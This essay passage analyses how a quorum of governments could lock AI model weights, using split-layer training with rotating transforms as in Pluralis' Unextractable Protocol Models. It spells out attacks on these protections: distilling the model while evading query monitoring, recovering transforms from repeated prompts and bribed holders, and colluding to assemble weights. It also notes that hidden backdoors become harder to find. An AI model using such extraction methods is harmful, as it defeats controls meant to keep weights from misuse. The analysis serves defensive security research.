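A ministry would have two advantages over these companies. It wouldn't need fraudulent accounts, because the quorum would have approved its questions, and it would need to copy only the skills its police use. If 10,000 robots each asked the locked model 20 questions a day, the ministry would collect 16 million answers in 80 days.

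At PUMA's speed, one set of servers would need more than 8,000 years to produce 16 million answers of 100 tokens each. This slowness makes the method impractical, but it also protects the model from imitation. Faster methods would weaken that protection.

The holders could watch for suspicious questions, as Anthropic does by looking for huge numbers of similar prompts that target the same narrow skill. But a police force's ordinary requests would look much like that, with thousands of robots asking where to stand and which street to close. The holders could also release only short orders and hide the model's reasoning, since the campaigns against Claude tried to collect its reasoning. The ministry would still have the robots' camera images and the orders that followed, which are useful examples for training a replacement.

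Limiting the total number of answers would help more. Cheng and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an attacker with unlimited authorised answers can always rebuild a model. The number of answers that is enough to reach a given accuracy is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d measures how complex the model is, ε is the error the attacker will accept, and δ is the chance that the attempt fails. If the attacker will accept twice the error, a quarter as many answers will do. The formula contains an unknown constant, so it can't tell a quorum how many answers are safe for a particular police model. If the holders set the limit too high, the ministry can train its replacement, and if they set it too low, the police lose the model in the middle of lawful work.

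## Unextractable Protocol Models: training without assembling the weights

Cryptographic sharing hides every weight from every holder, but it makes large models very slow. It is faster to let each holder read some of the weights, as long as nobody has all of them. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025) propose training and running a model this way from the start, so that even the developer never has a complete copy.

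*Unextractable Protocol Models* comes from researchers at Pluralis, a company that wants strangers to pool their computers, train a model together and share the income. The plan fails if a participant can leave with the whole model. Pluralis' *Article 2* describes the aim as ownership that does not rely on contracts or outside enforcement.

### Consecutive parts on different computers

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer turns a list of numbers into a new list for the next one. Long and colleagues cut the stack into consecutive stages and give them to different participants. To run the model, the first participant passes the text through its layers and sends the resulting numbers to the second, and so on until the last participant produces a token. During training, gradients travel back along the same chain, and each participant updates only its own weights.

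Every participant does ordinary arithmetic on plaintext weights, which is much faster than multiparty computation. Long and colleagues cite earlier systems that ran a model with 70 billion weights on separate computers at up to 6 tokens per second. At that speed, a 100-token instruction takes about 17 seconds, compared with four and a half hours for PUMA's much smaller model.

Splitting the weights does not by itself stop someone from stealing them piece by piece. In an open network, a participant could leave and rejoin under new names until they had copied every stage. With a quorum lock, a ministry could bribe or burgle the holders one after another.

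### Changing neighbouring parts together

Long and colleagues respond by regularly changing the parts so that copies from different times do not fit together. Suppose participant A multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and participant B multiplies the result by W₂. The whole model is then W₂W₁. As in Amulet's disguise, a secret matrix T and its inverse cancel out:

W₂W₁ = (W₂T⁻¹)(TW₁).

A replaces W₁ with TW₁, B replaces W₂ with W₂T⁻¹, and both delete T. The model still gives the same answers, but A now sends B different numbers.

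In the table, T has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), like the recipe in the Amulet example, and the input is (5, 4) each time.

| | Rows of A's part | Rows of B's part | A sends | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 2) and (0, 1) | (3, −8) and (1, −1) | (13, 4) | (7, 9) |
| Tuesday, after the change | (2, 5) and (1, 3) | (11, −19) and (2, −3) | (30, 17) | (7, 9) |
| Monday's A with Tuesday's B | (1, 2) and (0, 1) | (11, −19) and (2, −3) | (13, 4) | (67, 14) |

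A thief who knows T can repair the mismatch, and B briefly knew it on Tuesday. Newcomers therefore have to wait for two changes before they receive a part. After two changes, the thief needs the product of both transforms but has seen only the second.

Such changes can disrupt some steps in real networks. Many language models, for example, rescale each list of numbers by its size, which T can change. Long and colleagues add a matrix that restores the original size before this step. Skip connections, another common feature, help the defence. They add a layer's input to its output, which mixes the transforms from both neighbours into the same weights.

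### Ten thousand changes to a small model

Most of the experiments used orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The worst-case rounding error with these matrices grows in proportion to the number of transforms, whereas with others it can grow exponentially.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to two public models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. With weights stored at 4 bytes each, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, changed by less than 0.01. At 2 bytes, rounding errors accumulated until the models became unusable. They solved this by applying each transform to a more precise copy on disk and then loading a rounded version into the GPU.

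Unextractable Protocol Models estimates that a transform every 30 seconds would make Llama 3.2 1B respond 3% more slowly, exchange 0.1% more data and use 10% more GPU memory. The paper gives 0.05 seconds for one transform step. That is less than 0.2% of 30 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the 3% slowdown unless every layer needs its own step. The experiments simulated all the participants on one machine, so real network delays could change these figures.

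At that pace, 10,000 transforms cover only three and a half days, and a year would need about a million. By the researchers' formula, the error after a million transforms would still be small if the copy on disk used 8 bytes per weight, but they did not test this.

Unextractable Protocol Models reports training three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.9 billion tokens of text, with a new transform every 500,000 tokens. Orthogonal transforms left the final prediction error within 0.01 of normal training at every size, and training took 1.6% longer. Matrices that also stretched or shrank the numbers by up to about 10% did much worse, raising the largest model's error from 3.16 to 4.48.

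The method does not work with AdamW, the optimizer from the Llama 3 run, because AdamW averages squared gradients. After a transform, a weight's new gradient might be the sum of two old ones, g₁ + g₂, and its square is

g₁² + 2g₁g₂ + g₂².

AdamW does not store the middle term, so it cannot convert its records. Long and colleagues instead used Muon, a newer optimizer that needs only the average gradient.

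### Rebuilding a model from parts that do not fit

To estimate how much training an attacker would need, Long and colleagues joined layers of Llama 3.2 1B taken at different times, with a mismatch at every boundary. The combined model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. They then fine-tuned it until its perplexity fell to 20, close to the original model's. This took at least 60% of the text needed to train a model from scratch to the same perplexity. Reaching a perplexity of 17 took about 80%.

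This would protect a volunteer project well, because few participants could pay even a tenth of the training cost. A government might be able to pay 60%, but it could then probably afford to train its own model, which a lock on someone else's model would not prevent.

A more serious concern is that there may be an attack that needs less compute. The attacker in Long and colleagues' tests retrained the stitched model. A thief could instead leave the stolen parts alone and search only for the missing transform at each boundary. For Llama 3.2 1B, each transform has about 4.2 million numbers, while the model has over a billion weights. The researchers do not report trying this. They were also testing their own defence, in which their employer has a commercial interest. Weiss (2025), in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*, reported on the company's funding.

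A thief who can repeat the same inputs has an even easier method. In the small example, suppose the ministry sends the inputs (1, 0) and (5, 4) on both days:

1. For (1, 0), A sends (1, 0) on Monday and (2, 1) on Tuesday. The first column of T must therefore be (2, 1).
2. For (5, 4), A sends (13, 4) on Monday and (30, 17) on Tuesday. The first column accounts for 13 × (2, 1) = (26, 13), which leaves (4, 4).
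3. The remaining (4, 4) is four times the second column, so that column is (1, 1).

Two repeated inputs have revealed the whole transform. Long and colleagues describe this attack but consider it impractical, because in their network the same input is unlikely to reach the attacker's computers both times.

In a quorum lock, however, the ministry writes the requests. It could bribe holder A in January, bribe holder B in June, and send the same prompts both times. A would have recorded the numbers it sent, and B would record the numbers it received. For Llama 3.2 1B, two prompts of 1,024 tokens each would be enough if the 2,048 tokens were sufficiently different. Banning repeated prompts might not help, because in models of this type the numbers for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The ministry could get the same result by starting every request with the same long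 instruction.

As with replaced key shares, the holders also have to delete their old parts after each change. Otherwise, a ministry can bribe them one by one over the year, ask each for its January part, and fit those parts together.

### How many holders have to collude

All the parts fit together at any given moment, so holders who act at the same time can assemble the model. How many holders are needed depends on the number of spare copies.

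Long and colleagues give a formula for an open network that assigns computers to stages at random. An attacker who controls a fraction p of the computers has to obtain every stage within three consecutive transforms. With S stages and R copies of each, the chance of this is

(1 − (1 − p)^(3R))^S

for any particular three. Suppose the attacker controls 1% of the computers, the model has ten stages, and the transform changes every 30 seconds. With five copies of each stage, the formula gives a 0.3% chance of success within a year. With ten copies, it gives 78%. The calculation assumes that the attacker's computers get new places each time, which waiting periods and fixed assignments are meant to prevent.

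A quorum of nine governments would have known members with permanent parts, so the numbers can be counted directly:

| Arrangement | Fewest holders who can assemble the model | Fewest who can stop it | Share of the model each holder can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine parts, one per holder | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Three parts, with three copies of each | 3, one for each part | 3, all with the same part | 33% |
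| 126 parts, with four copies of each | 6 | 4 | 44% |

The last arrangement reproduces Forethought's six-of-nine threshold. Nine holders can form 126 different groups of five. For each group, the builder makes one part and gives it to the four holders outside the group. Every group of five then lacks exactly one part, while any six holders have all the parts between them. Llama 3 405B happens to have 126 layers, so each layer could be a part.

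But five holders would have 125 of the 126 layers in plaintext and could train a replacement for the missing one. Long and colleagues accept that someone with most of a model might complete it for a fraction of the original cost. If a key were split by Shamir's method so that six shares were required, five holders could learn nothing about the key from their shares.

These counts also hold only if each holder controls its own machines. If the ministry hosts the servers, it is in effect the only participant. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would host half of the machines and could read the parts on them unless enclaves protected those parts.

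### The operator's copy of Pluralis-8B

Pluralis has since tried splitting by layers on a larger scale. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens in May and June 2026. Over 40 days, 330 outside computers, most with consumer GPUs, took part over the internet. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a comparable data centre setup, and the model learned almost as well as in a reference run on a dedicated cluster. This is good evidence that the split works for a model of this size.

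Pluralis could have assembled the full model at any time during the run, so the run does not show that a developer can do without a complete copy. The company kept its own machines on all seven stages, ran the first and last stages alone, and saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 steps. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights, but this is true only of the outside contributors. An early snapshot of the run's public dashboard, Pluralis' *Agora*, showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power. The run also used AdamW, so it cannot have used the transforms in their published form.

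Around step 40,000, a large group of contributors left at the same time. Training continued, and the prediction error recovered within a few thousand steps. A volunteer project needs this resilience, but it also means the contributors could not have stopped the run by leaving. Holders have a veto only if there is at least one stage for which the operator has neither a copy nor a checkpoint. If only one holder had that stage, a fire at its data centre could destroy the model, so other holders would have to keep the spare copies.

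The quorum would also have to control admission. Pluralis ran a single service that decided who could join and which stage they got. It issued temporary credentials and could exclude a computer by not renewing them. An operator with this power could assign its own machines to every stage. If the credentials needed signatures from several holders, the service would help those holders keep the operator out.

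### The starting model and later updates

Anyone can safely generate the random weights that training starts from, because an untrained model is useless. But a party that runs the early steps alone can keep a partly trained model. Pluralis ran the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps alone, so it would have had a model trained on about 42 billion tokens even if it had then given up its machines.

If the holders instead start from a finished model, its supplier keeps a complete copy and could fine-tune it again for the same job, just as a developer could if it used enclaves only for fine-tuning. The split therefore prevents the developer from having a complete copy only if it covers all of training, including the early work that a company might prefer to do in its own data centre.

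The design is most useful to a quorum for later updates. Fine-tuning needs every stage, so a holder with the only copy of a stage can block an update by refusing to train that stage. With key splitting, the developer can keep the weights once the quorum has released them for fine-tuning, and can then make further changes alone.

However, most holders would not know what they were approving. The first holder receives the text and the last produces the model's predictions, while those in between receive only lists of numbers. A holder in the middle could not tell whether the model was learning to direct traffic or to break up protests. In Pluralis' system, separate programs called trainers choose the text and pass the numbers between stages. The holders would need to inspect the training data in advance and run the trainers themselves, or at least audit them. They would face the same problem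 with ordinary requests once the model is in service.

Long and colleagues warn that their design prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the complete weights, which could protect people who run harmful services. For a quorum, the design would make hidden backdoors harder to find, because researchers could not examine the whole model at once. Long and colleagues suggest that a diverse group of participants should jointly monitor the model's behaviour, but this could miss a backdoor, as could the Pentagon's tests of Claude.

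### From one billion weights to hundreds of billions

The largest model that Long and colleagues trained with transforms, GPT-2 XL, has about 1.5 billion weights. Trinity Large, an open model described in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026), has 400 billion, more than 250 times as many. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a run with 13 billion weights in September 2026, but that run was a systems test on only 62.4 billion tokens.

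Other groups have trained larger models over the internet, but a larger run is not necessarily closer to a quorum lock. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model with 10 billion weights on up to 14 computing nodes at a time, and a more recent project reached 72 billion. Long and colleagues point out that most collaborative training gives every node a complete copy of the model. Any one of such a project's many owners can therefore leave with the weights.

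Slow connections are a smaller problem for governments than for volunteers, because governments could link their data centres with much faster lines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model with 671 billion weights over home connections would take 5,000 years with the simplest method. Larger models need less communication per calculation. According to Avraham and colleagues, doubling the length of the lists that pass between stages doubles the traffic but quadruples the calculation in each stage.

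The transforms take more computation as the lists grow. Llama 3 405B uses lists of 16,384 numbers, eight times as long as those in Llama 3.2 1B. Generating a random orthogonal matrix takes work roughly proportional to the cube of its width, so each transform would need about 8³ = 512 times as much computation. The holders could prepare transforms in advance or change them less often, though less frequent changes would give a thief more time to collect parts that fit together.

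Compression could also make the transforms easier to recover. For Pluralis-8B, the company reduced the 5,120 numbers per token that pass between stages to about 51. If the transforms acted only on those 51 numbers, a thief would have to find 2,601 numbers (51 × 51) at each boundary instead of 26 million, and 51 suitable repeated tokens could reveal them.
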